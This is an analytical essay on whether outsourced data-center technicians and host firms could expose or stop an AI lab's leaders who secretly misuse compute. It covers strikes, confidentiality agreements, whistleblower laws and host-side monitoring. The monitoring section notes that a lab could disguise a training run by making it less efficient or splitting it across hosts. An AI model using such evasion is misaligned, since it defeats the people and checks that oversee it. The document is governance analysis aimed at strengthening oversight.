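Employers were competing hard for skilled workers in 2026. Randstad, a recruiting company, analyzed more than 50 million job listings and found that demand for heating and cooling engineers had risen 67% since late 2022 (Angelo, 2026, *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K*). Broadstaff, a staffing firm, said shortages were already affecting construction schedules and the long-term reliability of data centers. Both firms earn money by finding workers, so they have an interest in describing a crisis. But their clients are acting as if there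 is one, with construction companies offering extra benefits to fill data-center jobs (Obando, 2026, *‘It’s about taking care of people’*).

A labor shortage mostly makes it easier for workers to leave. An electrician with three job offers can quit on principle and lose little, but the lab may never learn why she left. A shortage also doesn't protect everyone in the trade. A month after Sandu's accident, the recruiter asked him whether he knew other testers, because the company was hiring more.

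The shortage may also be temporary. Much of the demand comes from construction, and when building slows, many trained electricians will look for steadier work. Companies are also training more workers. In April 2026 Meta and the real-estate company CBRE announced a program to recruit and train data-center technicians, and the asset manager BlackRock is spending $100 million to train people in the trades.

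Remote operation reduces the need for people on site. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, with nobody there to repair them. AI processors run hotter and fail more often, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a data center can run for a long time without anyone visiting. AI can also make replacement technicians useful sooner. A newcomer wearing a camera can follow an AI system's instructions on which cable to move without knowing the site. This weakens a refusal by experienced technicians, because their knowledge of the site is much of what they can withhold.

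Robots seem further away. Randstad found that demand for robotics technicians had more than doubled since late 2022, so companies are installing more robots of some kind. But the firms closest to AI data centers were still looking for workers in 2026. Fluidstack wanted suppliers of technicians, electricians and guards, and Meta is unlikely to have started a training program if it expected machines to do the work within a year or two.

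A lab worried about a strike could install spare servers instead of waiting for robots to do repairs. At the failure rate estimated from Meta's figures, a site with about 13% more servers than it needed could run without repairs for 44 days, the length of the guards' strike at Pantex. But few labs will want to leave that many servers idle while computing is scarce.

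## What contracts and the law let a contractor disclose

A technician who can't stop a lab's machines can still tell someone what she has seen. That takes little leverage, but she needs a way to reach someone who can act, and some protection afterward.

### From the data hall to someone who can act

Suppose a staffing firm has placed a technician with a host firm, at a site where one lab rents all the machines. The lab has announced that it has paused training there for safety reasons. For three weeks she has replaced parts in a hall that runs at full load every night, and a colleague has asked her to leave those repairs off the weekly report. She suspects that the lab's leaders are using the computers in secret. If she raises it in the usual order, her worry has to get past four people:

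1. Her shift supervisor at the host firm. He can tell her that what customers do with their machines is none of her business, and most of the time he would be right.
2. Her account manager at the staffing firm. This person may never have visited the site, and wants the host firm to keep taking the agency's technicians.
3. The host firm's site manager. He can check the power readings, but the lab may be the firm's largest customer.
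4. The lab's site lead. She may be the first person in the chain who knows exactly what the lab promised, but she also works for the leaders under suspicion.

If each of the four has a 50% chance of passing the worry on, it gets past all of them about 6% of the time. Whoever hears it then is getting a fourth-hand account of a busy server room.

The technician could skip the chain and write to a regulator, but it isn't obvious which one. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's frontier AI law by a legal research group, finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken a law, and the state emergency office that collects incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. Her report could therefore lead to no action.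 A reporter wouldn't need a legal mandate to investigate, but would want documents, and disclosures to the press usually have the least legal protection.

### The agreements she has signed

She has probably signed at least one confidentiality agreement, and possibly separate ones with the staffing firm, the host firm and the lab. These agreements often cover everything a worker learns on site, sometimes including the customer's name. Labs have good reasons to want them, since a drawing of a data hall is useful to a thief. But the same terms also cover information that a hall is running when it should be idle.

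In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI employee, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An outsourced technician has no equity to lose, but a lawsuit could still ruin her, and she is less likely to attract the publicity that helped Kokotajlo.

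US law limits these agreements. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has protected anyone, including contractors' staff, who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This protects the technician from liability for revealing the secret but not from losing her job, and it doesn't apply if what she saw was alarming but legal. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US stock markets, also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed a similar rule for AI.

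California's SB 53 restricts contracts as well as workplace policies, so a lab can't cancel the law's whistleblower protections with a broad confidentiality agreement, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out. But in the text on FindLaw, the restriction applies to developers and their "covered employees", so it does not appear to cover an agreement between a technician and her staffing firm.

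An agreement can also deter contractors from disclosing information even where it is unenforceable. Few technicians will pay a lawyer to find out which parts are void, and the agreement seldom makes that clear.

### Removal from the site

A client can usually require a supplier to take a particular worker off its site, often without giving a reason. The worker has not been dismissed, but unless the supplier pays people between placements, she has no income until it places her again.

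Labs need some power to have contract workers removed, because they can't wait for a hearing before they exclude a suspected spy. But a worker who sues for retaliation generally has to show that her employer punished her because of what she disclosed. If the lab asked for her removal, the lab had the motive but may not legally be her employer. The staffing firm is her employer, but it can truthfully say that it moved her because a client asked. She then has to prove that the lab was a joint employer, or that the staffing firm knew why the lab wanted her gone. Joint employment is harder to prove when a lab directs a vendor without managing its workers.

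Congress has dealt with part of this problem for federal contractors. 41 U.S.C. 4712 forbids a contractor to punish a whistleblower even if a government official requests it, except under certain binding orders. GovExec (2025) reported that a 2025 bill would have removed the exception. A similar rule for private clients could stop a lab from getting rid of a technician through her employer. Or a contract could let the lab exclude her at once but require that her pay continue while an outsider examines the reason.

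### Shannon Wait's badge

Shannon Wait lost her access to a Google data center in this way in 2021. Modis, a staffing firm, paid her $15 an hour to replace failed hard drives and other parts at the site in Berkeley County, South Carolina. That winter a full-time Google employee got a replacement for a broken water bottle, but Wait did not because she was a contractor. She complained on Facebook about her treatment and expressed support for the Alphabet Workers Union, which admits Google's contract workers as well as its employees.

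By her account, managers told her that the post broke her confidentiality agreement and made her a security risk. They took her badge and laptop, someone escorted her out, and Modis suspended her.

The union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging among other things that managers had forbidden workers to discuss their pay. The parties had settled by the end of March. Wait's suspension ended, and Google agreed to post a notice at the site about workers' right to discuss pay and conditions. Google did not admit wrongdoing or accept that it was one of her employers.

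Wait won quickly because she had complained about working conditions, US labor law protects such complaints, and a union took up her case. If she had written about what Google was running on the machines, the same charge would probably have failed. Her case also shows how broadly managers can interpret confidentiality. A technician who learned that a colleague had lost her badge over a post about a water bottle would probably say nothing about a secret training run.

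### Who the whistleblower laws protect

Early drafts of California's SB 53 would have let any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer qualify as a whistleblower, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The last amendment covered only employees with certain duties, as defined in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* lists this among the notable differences between the two laws.

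Congress has been more willing to include contractors. The older statute on federal contracts, published on GovInfo, covers contractors' staff, and Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover contractors in AI. The table shows how these measures and the EU's whistleblower directive would apply to a technician employed by a host firm who suspects that a lab's leaders are secretly using the firm's computers. The verdicts are interpretations of the wording, since no court seems to have decided such a case.

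| Law | Person it protects | Status in December 2026 | Would it protect the technician? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | In force | Almost certainly not, if she warns of a danger | Public.Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | Davis Polk |
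| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | "an employee" or "an independent contractor", current or former | A bill in Congress | Probably, against the firm that pays her | U.S. Senate |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | "An employee of a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee, or personal services contractor" | In force | Only if her firm has federal work and her report fits the listed subjects | GovInfo |
| EU whistleblower directive | "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers" | Has covered the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Yes, if she works in the EU and reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Directive 2019/1937 |

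Under SB 53, who employs the technician may matter more than what she does. LawAI notes that a broad reading of the definition could cover anyone responsible for information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. On that reading, even a guard at the door might qualify if the lab employed him. LawAI also thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company for a long time could argue in court that they are employees.

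A bigger obstacle is how few dangers the law covers. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI points out that a cyberattack or murder by a model doesn't count if a human directed it. So even a covered engineer at the lab may have no protection under this part of the law for warning that the chief executive plans to use a model as a weapon, unless the plan involves another danger the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon.

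An older California law may help more, because it protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law to the government. SB 53 preserves that right for employees it doesn't otherwise cover, and it also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If the technician worked in California, she could perhaps report that the announced pause was false, and her own firm could not lawfully punish her for it. If it did, the state could fine the firm up to $10,000 per violation, and she could also sue for damages.

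*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes detailed obligations for developers, but a whistleblower in New York has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which New York expanded in 2021 (Popovich, 2021, *New York Governor Signs Whistleblower Legislation*). That law covers many individual contractors and, by LawAI's account, protects warnings about significant harm to even one person. A technician at one of Fluidstack's New York sites for Anthropic may therefore have better protection than one in California. A technician at Abilene would have much less, because Texas has no comparable law for private employees in general, only the narrow rule about refusing to commit a crime.

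Grassley's bill would protect workers nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

The bill's definition of an employer may leave a gap for agency workers. It covers anyone who pays a covered individual "in exchange for the covered individual providing work to the person" (U.S. Senate, 2025). A staffing firm pays the technician, but she arguably provides the work to the host firm, and the lab that asks for her removal may pay her nothing. A judge might well overlook the gap, but each company could argue that it is not her employer. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would avoid much of this problem by protecting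 everyone who has been granted access by a company, whoever pays them. The amendments would also protect people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe to be illegal.

Congress could also take protection away. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would override certain state AI laws but includes whistleblower protections of its own.

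Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have federal contracts, so 41 U.S.C. 4712 could cover their technicians. But a technician's report has to concern matters such as a violation of law related to a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. USAID OIG's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* lists inspectors general, members of Congress, law enforcement officials and the contractor's own investigators among those who may receive the report, but it does not list journalists.

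A bill to strengthen the rules for contractors is close to passing. The version the Senate approved in May 2026 replaces "an employee" with "a protected individual" in the parallel statute for defense contractors (congress.wiki, 2026). *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the House debated the bill on November 30 and approved it by voice, but postponed the vote when a member objected that too few were present. Representative Glenn Grothman told the House that, according to the housing department's inspector general, gaps in protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward.

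The EU directive fits the technician best. It covers breaches at organizations she deals with through her work, including ones that don't employ her. Her confidentiality agreement can't make a protected report unlawful, and the directive forbids reprisals such as suspension, blacklisting and early cancellation of a contract for services. She can go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time. But she must have reasonable grounds to think the lab breached the AI Act, which mostly regulates models that companies put on the European market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a set threshold of training computation, so a large secret training run could be a breach. Lawyers may disagree about whether that duty covers a model the lab doesn't release. The largest sites are also in the United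 States, where the directive is not law.

The most useful law for an outsourced technician may be the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. In 2014, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the act's whistleblower protections extend to employees of a public company's private contractors. Once Anthropic goes public, as it plans to, a Fluidstack technician might have a claim if her firm punished her for reporting a reasonable belief that Anthropic's leaders were deceiving shareholders about how they use the company's computers. The act might not protect her for reporting misuse that shareholders would welcome.

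### Edward Snowden and a technician at AT&T

Edward Snowden had far more access than any technician in these examples. In the spring of 2013 he worked at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii as an employee of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, after a similar job there with Dell. His work on the agency's computer systems let him read and copy a huge number of secret documents. He gave some of them to journalists, who revealed that June that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Booz Allen dismissed him, and prosecutors charged him with theft and with violations of the Espionage Act, under which courts have not accepted a public-interest defense. He has lived in Russia since.

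People still dispute what protection Edward Snowden had. President Barack Obama said that a 2012 directive already protected whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies, but it did not clearly extend to contractors' staff. A 1998 law set out how such workers could take concerns to Congress but did not protect them from reprisals. The contractor statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, came into force a few weeks after the first stories based on his leaks and excludes the intelligence agencies, as PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §4712* notes. Congress extended protection to staff of the agencies' contractors in 2018, but that protection does not cover giving secrets to a newspaper.

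Snowden says he had raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The agency said it found only one relevant email, a question about legal authorities. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he was no whistleblower and that most of what he took concerned military and intelligence programs unrelated to Americans' privacy. Federal appeals courts ruled in 2015 and 2020 that the phone program had been unlawful, but the law still did not protect him for disclosing it. He also lost more than $5 million in earnings from a book and speeches because he had not submitted them for government review, as his confidentiality agreements required.

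His success depended on logical access, since the documents he copied could be understood without explanation. An outsourced technician is more likely to resemble Mark Klein, who worked for AT&T in San Francisco. Around 2003, Klein learned of a locked room in the company's building that only someone cleared by the National Security Agency could enter. He learned from wiring documents that equipment was copying internet traffic and sending it into the room. He retired in 2004 and gave the documents to a civil liberties group in early 2006, when it was preparing to sue AT&T. In 2008, Congress gave the phone companies immunity, which ended the case. Klein's case shows that someone who maintains cables can sometimes recognize an abuse, but he had diagrams that explained what he saw, and he waited until his employer could no longer fire him.

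### The chance that anyone speaks

If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of *N* exposes an abuse is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Here *N* is the number of people in the whole group, including those who know nothing, so *p* is the chance that a given person notices something, understands it and then tells someone who can act. The values below are invented.

| Group | Notices | Understands | Tells | *p* | *N* | Chance of exposure |
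|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 50% | 50% | 2% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 99% |
| Operators | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 2% |
| Operators with better protection | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 200 | 10% |

The researchers and the operators in the first two rows are equally willing to tell someone what they know. The operators' *p* is 50 times lower only because they notice and understand less. Laws and contracts mostly affect the last step, the willingness to tell. Making operators five times as willing raises the chance of exposure from 2% to 10%, and making them five times as likely to understand what they see would raise it by the same amount.

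With *p* at 0.01%, it would take about 46,000 operators to reach a 99% chance. That figure assumes the operators are independent of one another, which they aren't, because they share an employer and lack the same information. For example, no operator will notice a secret project if leaders run it on machines that look like all the others, but dozens may notice if it needs an unusual delivery.

Suppose one abuse in ten leaves signs on site. For *p* to average 0.01%, each operator's chance of exposing the abuse must be 0.1% in those cases and zero in the others. With 200 operators, the chance of exposure is 0.1 × (1 − 0.999^200), or 1.8%, almost the same as before. With 46,000 it is only 10%, because nine abuses in ten leave nothing for them to report. Researchers' chances of exposing an abuse are not independent either. If leaders could hide a project from all researchers one time in four,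 the chance of exposure could not exceed 75%, however many the lab employed.

Silence spreads among workers who share an employer. The same supervisor hears every complaint and can ignore them all, and when one technician loses her badge after complaining, the others become less willing to speak. Speaking up can also spread, because once one person has gone to a regulator, colleagues who saw the same thing can confirm it at less risk to themselves.

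Dividing the work among several firms weakens a strike, but it may make exposure of misconduct slightly more likely. If a site's technicians, mechanics and guards have different employers, no single manager can suppress all their reports, although the lab can still ask each firm to remove any worker who makes one.

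## When the host firm itself is the check

A lab can't remove the firm that runs its site as easily as it can a troublesome technician, who can be gone within a day. The host firm has its own executives, lawyers and regulators, and it can cut off the lab's access to the machines. It might therefore restrain the lab's leaders even if none of its technicians could. A few executives at the host would decide whether to do so, and the technicians would matter mainly as possible sources of information for them.

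### What a host can find out

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that host firms could help regulate AI much as banks help prevent money laundering. Governments require banks to identify their customers, keep records, watch for suspicious transactions and block some of them. A host could protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what a lab tells regulators, and cut off a lab that breaks the rules. Few firms can supply computing on the scale AI labs need, and each typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator could reach many labs through a few hosts.

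The proposal relies largely on information that hosts already have. The researchers read hosts' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that hosts record power use and network traffic between machines, and often how hard the processors are working, for billing and maintenance. The first two columns of the table give their assessment of what a host could do in 2024. The third column is an inference from that assessment to a lab.

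| Task for the host | Feasible in 2024? | Use against a lab's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Tell large-scale training from answering customers | Probably | Test a claim that the lab has paused training |
| Estimate how much computation a job used | Yes | Test a claim that a model is too small to report |
| Learn which data or safety tests the lab used | Not without reading its code or data | None yet |
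| Cut off a customer's whole account | Yes, and hosts already do it | Stop any abuse that needs the host's machines |
| Block one model and leave the others running | Not without reading the lab's code or data | None yet |

A rough estimate of computation takes only arithmetic. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 processors for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the lab could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If the host's data show that the processors ran at 40% of capacity, the actual total was about 10^26. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that size, until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

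The technician who suspected secret training during an announced pause had little evidence, but her firm's executives could compare the hall's power use and network traffic with those of known training runs. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on this kind of data told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers who built such tools mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means falsely reporting a lab to a regulator. A lab could also disguise a training run by making it less efficient, or split it among several hosts so that no host saw all of it.

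Some hosts see less than this. At Abilene, Oracle owns the servers and could probably study their traffic, while Crusoe may see little more than how much electricity they use and how much heat they produce. In most cases even Oracle, like its technicians, could catch the AI company's leaders only if they had broken a specific promise.

### How Amazon cut off Parler

Heim and colleagues point out that even under Biden's order, the government could not require hosts to cut off anyone except certain foreign customers. A host's power over an American lab comes mainly from the contract between them.

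Judge Barbara Rothstein (2021), in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc*, quotes from the agreement that Amazon's cloud business signed in 2018 with Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. The power to suspend works like this:

1. The customer promises to follow Amazon's policies. These forbid, among other things, activities "that may be harmful to others, our operations or reputation".
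2. If Amazon determines that the customer has broken the agreement, it may suspend service "immediately upon notice".
3. Whenever Amazon may suspend service, it may also end the agreement, without the 30 days to fix a breach that a neighboring clause provides.

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. On January 9, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend Parler's account at the end of the next day because Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline on the night of January 10. It later acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 such posts. Amazon said it had raised the problem repeatedly in the preceding weeks, while Parler said it first heard that it was in breach only hours before the cutoff.

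Parler sued the next morning. On January 21 Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore service, partly because Parler had not denied breaking the policy. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that by then Parler had only a bare-bones web presence, on a Russian-owned service. Parler relaunched in mid-February with a smaller American host, about five weeks after Amazon cut it off.

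On these terms, Amazon could suspend a lab for almost anything that damaged Amazon's reputation. But a lab that spends billions of dollars with a host can negotiate its own contract, and would presumably demand notice and time to fix a breach. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, for example, has a 90-day notice period, but it is unclear from the reported terms whether SpaceX could suspend service sooner for misuse of its machines.

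### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft was slower to act against a much more important customer. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls it had recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. In May, Microsoft had announced that a review of its work for the Israeli military found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, led by an outside law firm, and noted that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance. On September 25, 50 days after the article, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

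In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had not opened the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They examined Microsoft's own financial records, emails and internal documents. These supported parts of The Guardian's story, showing that Israel's defense ministry was using Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

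The same combination could work against a lab's leaders, as long as the lab still employed researchers who understood its projects. A researcher might know what a secret project was for, the host could confirm from its records that the project was using 10,000 processors, and neither would need to break into the other's systems.

Some Microsoft employees had protested its work for the Israeli military. The New Arab reported that the protests ended with a dozen employees fired or arrested. Smith credits the newspaper in his message and does not mention the protests, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced the executives who decided what to disable and when.

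The unit seems to have lost little. According to a Guardian story excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. Amnesty International says Microsoft also kept supplying other products to the ministry.

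Amazon gave Parler about a day's warning and caught it unprepared, while Microsoft investigated first and gave its customer seven weeks to leave. A lab's leaders could copy a model's weights to another host in far less than seven weeks, and a fairer investigation would give them more time. One compromise, which Heim and colleagues suggest, is for the host to slow or limit only the suspicious job during the investigation.

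Processors are much harder to replace than storage. In the earlier example of a lab with five equal sites, a walkout at one site cost the lab one day of its total computing. If the host itself closed the site to the lab, and the lab needed six months to find equivalent machines, the lab would lose 36 days of its total computing. Its leaders could still protect a secret project by moving it to the other four sites. To prevent that, several hosts would have to share information and act together, and competing hosts might break antitrust law by doing so.

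### What a suspension would cost the host

Parler was a minor customer for Amazon, but Anthropic pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year in rent. Few executives would give up that revenue because of a suspicion.

If a host learns of an abuse and stays silent, the public may later blame it, with probability *q* and at a cost of *L*. If it suspends the lab instead, it loses the rent *R*, except for a share *s* that it recovers by renting the machines to someone else. A host that cares only about money will suspend the lab if *qL* is greater than (1 − *s*)*R*. Suppose a year's rent is $15 billion and the chance of blame is 10%. If the host can recover 80% of the rent, suspension costs it $3 billion, so it will suspend the lab only if the blame would cost more than $30 billion. If nobody else wants the machines, that threshold rises to $150 billion.

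Hosts can therefore best afford to act against a lab when computing is scarce, especially if they are large cloud companies with waiting lists. Fluidstack, which custom-builds sites for Anthropic, would probably take longer to find another tenant, and TensorWave is building capacity that only OpenAI will use. A firm that has borrowed against a single lab's payments might not survive suspending service to that lab.

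Hosts that have invested in the lab, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have in Anthropic, would also lose money on their shares. If a host owned 10% of a lab worth $500 billion, and a suspension reduced the lab's value by a fifth, the host's stake would lose $10 billion. Heim and colleagues warn that hosts and labs with such close ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and later perhaps rules to keep hosts independent of their customers. Under such a scheme, a technician at the host might be more useful as a check on her employer than on the lab.

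Microsoft was OpenAI's main host and largest outside investor in November 2023, when its job offers helped Sam Altman defeat the board. A host with a large stake in a lab thus sided with the lab's leader. But nobody had accused Altman of misusing Microsoft's computers, so the case doesn't show how Microsoft would respond to such an abuse.

A host that competes with the lab has the opposite bias. Parler claimed that Amazon had cut it off to help Twitter, which had just signed a hosting deal with Amazon. Rothstein found no evidence of this, and Amazon had not yet begun to host Twitter's main service. If Google or SpaceX cut off Anthropic, the same accusation would be much easier to believe. Even if the host had discovered a real abuse, Anthropic's leaders could call the suspension sabotage, and fear of being sued might keep an honest rival from acting.

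When Google runs Google DeepMind's models in its own data centers, there is no outside host that could object. Heim and colleagues would apply the same reporting rules to companies that host their own models, so that a lab could not avoid the rules by owning its computers. But the executives who enforced the rules would work for the same parent company as the lab's leaders.

### Who would restrain the host?

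A host's executives might threaten to cut off a lab unless it gives them shares, cheap access to its models or a say in what it builds. If they wanted power for themselves, they would already control the machines that several labs depend on. The dispute about insiders at Anthropic began with a related worry, that a host's executives might steal the weights.

Courts would offer a lab limited protection. Rothstein noted that Parler could not rely on the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not private companies such as Amazon. Parler was also cut off the whole time she was deciding. A lab with a carefully negotiated contract would probably have a stronger case, but its models could be offline while it argued that case.

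Heim and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee the hosts too, with spot checks, a registry of advanced chips and possibly licenses. They would also separate finding a violation from punishing it. In most cases, the host would report a suspicion, a regulator would investigate, and the lab could appeal. A host's executives could not then easily use a suspension to settle a business dispute. But this would give much of the executives' power to the government, which may have its own dispute with the lab.

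### The Pentagon and Anthropic's suppliers

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and rejected his final demand on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

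Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made each choose between its military contracts and Anthropic. If they had chosen the contracts, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power, even though no official had inspected a data center or accused anyone of misusing one.

The formal decision in early March was narrower. It labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from certain military systems. KQ2 reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded Claude could remain available to every customer except the Defense Department, and that Google and Amazon announced much the same. Later that month, a government lawyer conceded in court that Hegseth's broader announcement had no legal effect.

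Microsoft (2026) also supported Anthropic in court, filing a brief on how the label affected suppliers. The department had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave its contractors no time, so they would have to start rebuilding products immediately. Microsoft argued that even permitted work with Anthropic would carry new risks, because the government had called the company a threat to national security and might later ban all dealings with it. Microsoft had money at stake because it sells products that use Claude, but its argument is plausible. Suppliers can leave a lab because of such a label even if nobody orders them to. The Decoder reported that some defense contractors had already told their employees to use other models.

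The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully, partly because it relied on two statutes. In August, in a case about the first statute, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second statute by two votes to one, finding that the department had ample support for seeing a security risk in its continued use of Claude. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

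The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage hosts from suspending a lab. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the second statute covers companies that might manipulate a system to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority ruled that a company's motive doesn't matter and that to "deny" can mean declining to allow something. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor would then count as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

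Suppose the military relies on a lab's models, and a host suspends the lab because the lab's chief executive is misusing them. The host would be withholding a service from the military, and under the majority's reading its good reasons might not help. The court did not decide such a case, and the statute may not cover one, but a cautious lawyer at Amazon or Microsoft would have to mention the risk.

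Officials defend this kind of government reach by arguing that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the military operates. It might also be the only way to stop a lab whose leaders were planning to seize power, if all their staff were AI systems and their hosts were afraid of losing the lab's business. A president could order Amazon and Oracle to shut off the machines the same day.

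In the only large test so far, however, the government used its suppliers against a lab that had refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans. A president who wanted to keep power illegally could do the same, first to make labs drop their limits and then to stop hosts from interfering. By Anthropic's undisputed account in court, Hegseth had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. A similar order could require a host to keep serving a lab it wanted to cut off.

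Pressure through suppliers is more likely to work as a check if the government has to show its evidence and let the lab answer before suppliers cut it off. Anthropic had no such chance. Lin first blocked the government's measures on March 26, 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, and her order took effect a week later. If Anthropic's hosts had acted as quickly as Amazon did against Parler, the lab could have spent a month without most of its computers before a court intervened. Anthropic kept its computers because three very large companies had their lawyers read the government's order narrowly and did no more than it required. A small host with one big military contract might have complied on the day of the announcement.

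## Whether labs should employ these workers directly

OpenAI will have to decide who repairs the machines at the campus it leased in August 2026, where no cloud company fills Oracle's role. Hiring the technicians directly might fix two weaknesses of outsourced operators, who know little about a lab's promises and often fall outside whistleblower laws. But OpenAI's leaders would then control the hiring, pay and dismissal of people who might need to restrain them.

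### What changes with the employer

If the lab directly employed the technician who suspected secret training during an announced pause, she could probably read internal messages about the pause and ask a researcher what it covered. California's SB 53 might protect her if her duties included managing the risk of serious incidents. If the lab dismissed her for speaking up, it couldn't argue that some other company was her employer. She could also join technicians at the lab's other sites in a strike over working conditions and picket the lab itself.

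A worker hired directly by the lab would also lose some independence. Her stock in the lab would give her a reason to stay silent, and if the lab wanted her gone, she would have no outside employer to move her to another client. At Abilene, an improper order from OpenAI has to pass through Oracle's managers, but if OpenAI employed the workers directly, nobody outside the lab would need to hear of it.

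The comparisons below are inferences, since no study seems to have tested them in data centers.

| Condition | The lab employs everyone | One outside firm | Several outside firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Best, if the lab briefs its operations staff | Little about models, but a view of every site | Little, and scattered among firms |
| Willingness | Stock and mission can favor silence or refusal | Loyalty mostly to a firm that wants the lab's business | Loyalties differ from firm to firm |
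| Leverage | Staff at all sites could strike together | Staff or the firm itself could stop work at every site | Low, because the lab can replace one firm at a time |
| Protection | Most legal rights, but leaders control pay and dismissal | Fewer rights, but perhaps a job with another client | Fewer rights, but no single manager can silence everyone |

Using several firms may divide the work less than it appears to. Salute, an outsourcing company, serves 80% of data-center operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. Its services include guards, from the start of construction through daily operation. The figure doesn't show how much of each operator's work Salute does, but two labs with different host firms could easily have guards from the same company.

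Direct employment helps operators most by giving them knowledge, which is what they most lack. But the lab decides what its employees learn. Leaders willing to brief their own technicians could also brief an outside firm's, and leaders with a secret project would hide it from both. This advantage therefore can't be relied on when leaders behave badly, which is when their control over employees' pay and dismissal matters most. Employees' legal protection doesn't depend on leaders' goodwill, but legislators can extend it to contractors without changing who employs them, as the EU has done.

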